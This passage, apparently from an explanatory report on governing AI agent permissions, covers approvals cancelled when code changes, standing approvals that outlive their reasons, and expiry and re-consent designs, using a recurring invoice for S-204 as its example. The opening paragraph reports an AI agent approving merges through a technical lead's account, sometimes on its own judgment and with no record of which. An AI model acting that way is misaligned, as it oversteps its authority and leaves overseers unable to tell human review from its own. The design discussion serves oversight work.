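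Cancelling an approval when a record changes does little good if nobody reads the new request. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software startup where GitHub dismissed approvals whenever someone pushed new code. From October 3, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those from a dependency-updating bot, had a valid approval for the exact version merged. But 71 of them rested only on approvals that an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The agent was sometimes passing on his decision and sometimes making its own, and no record showed which. Manji doesn't blame repeat requests for this, but a company that frequently cancels approvals gives its reviewers a reason to automate their replies.

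### Standing approvals

A standing approval covers actions that nobody has seen yet, such as paying S-204's monthly invoice up to €2,000. It can easily remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found methods for granting and checking permissions but almost none for making them expire.

One solution is to stop the standing approval from authorising anything directly. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a long-lived delegation can only produce short-lived ones, one for each cycle of work, and the system fetches the latest policy before each cycle. Santos-Grueiro similarly counts an "Allow Always" rule as an approval only if the service that issued it derives a separate permission for each exact action from a recorded scope that covers every part of the request.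 For S-204, the finance system would create a new permission each month for that month's amount and account. A withdrawal or a tighter policy would then take effect by the next payment.

The standing approval also needs an end date and a limit on total spending, and certain events should end it sooner. *Anumati* (2026), which deals with agents that agree to a service's rules, requires fresh consent when the rules change, when the agent's capabilities change, or when the agent starts acting for a different person. A change in capabilities is easy to overlook because a company may replace the model behind an agent while the agent keeps its name and account. The new model may interpret a written limit differently.

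The same three events are good reasons to review S-204's standing approval, and so is the manager leaving or losing the right to approve payments. A change of S-204's bank account should end the approval immediately. The manager agreed to regular payments to an account she knew, and if the new account belongs to a fraudster, the standing approval would allow monthly payments to him without anyone checking them.
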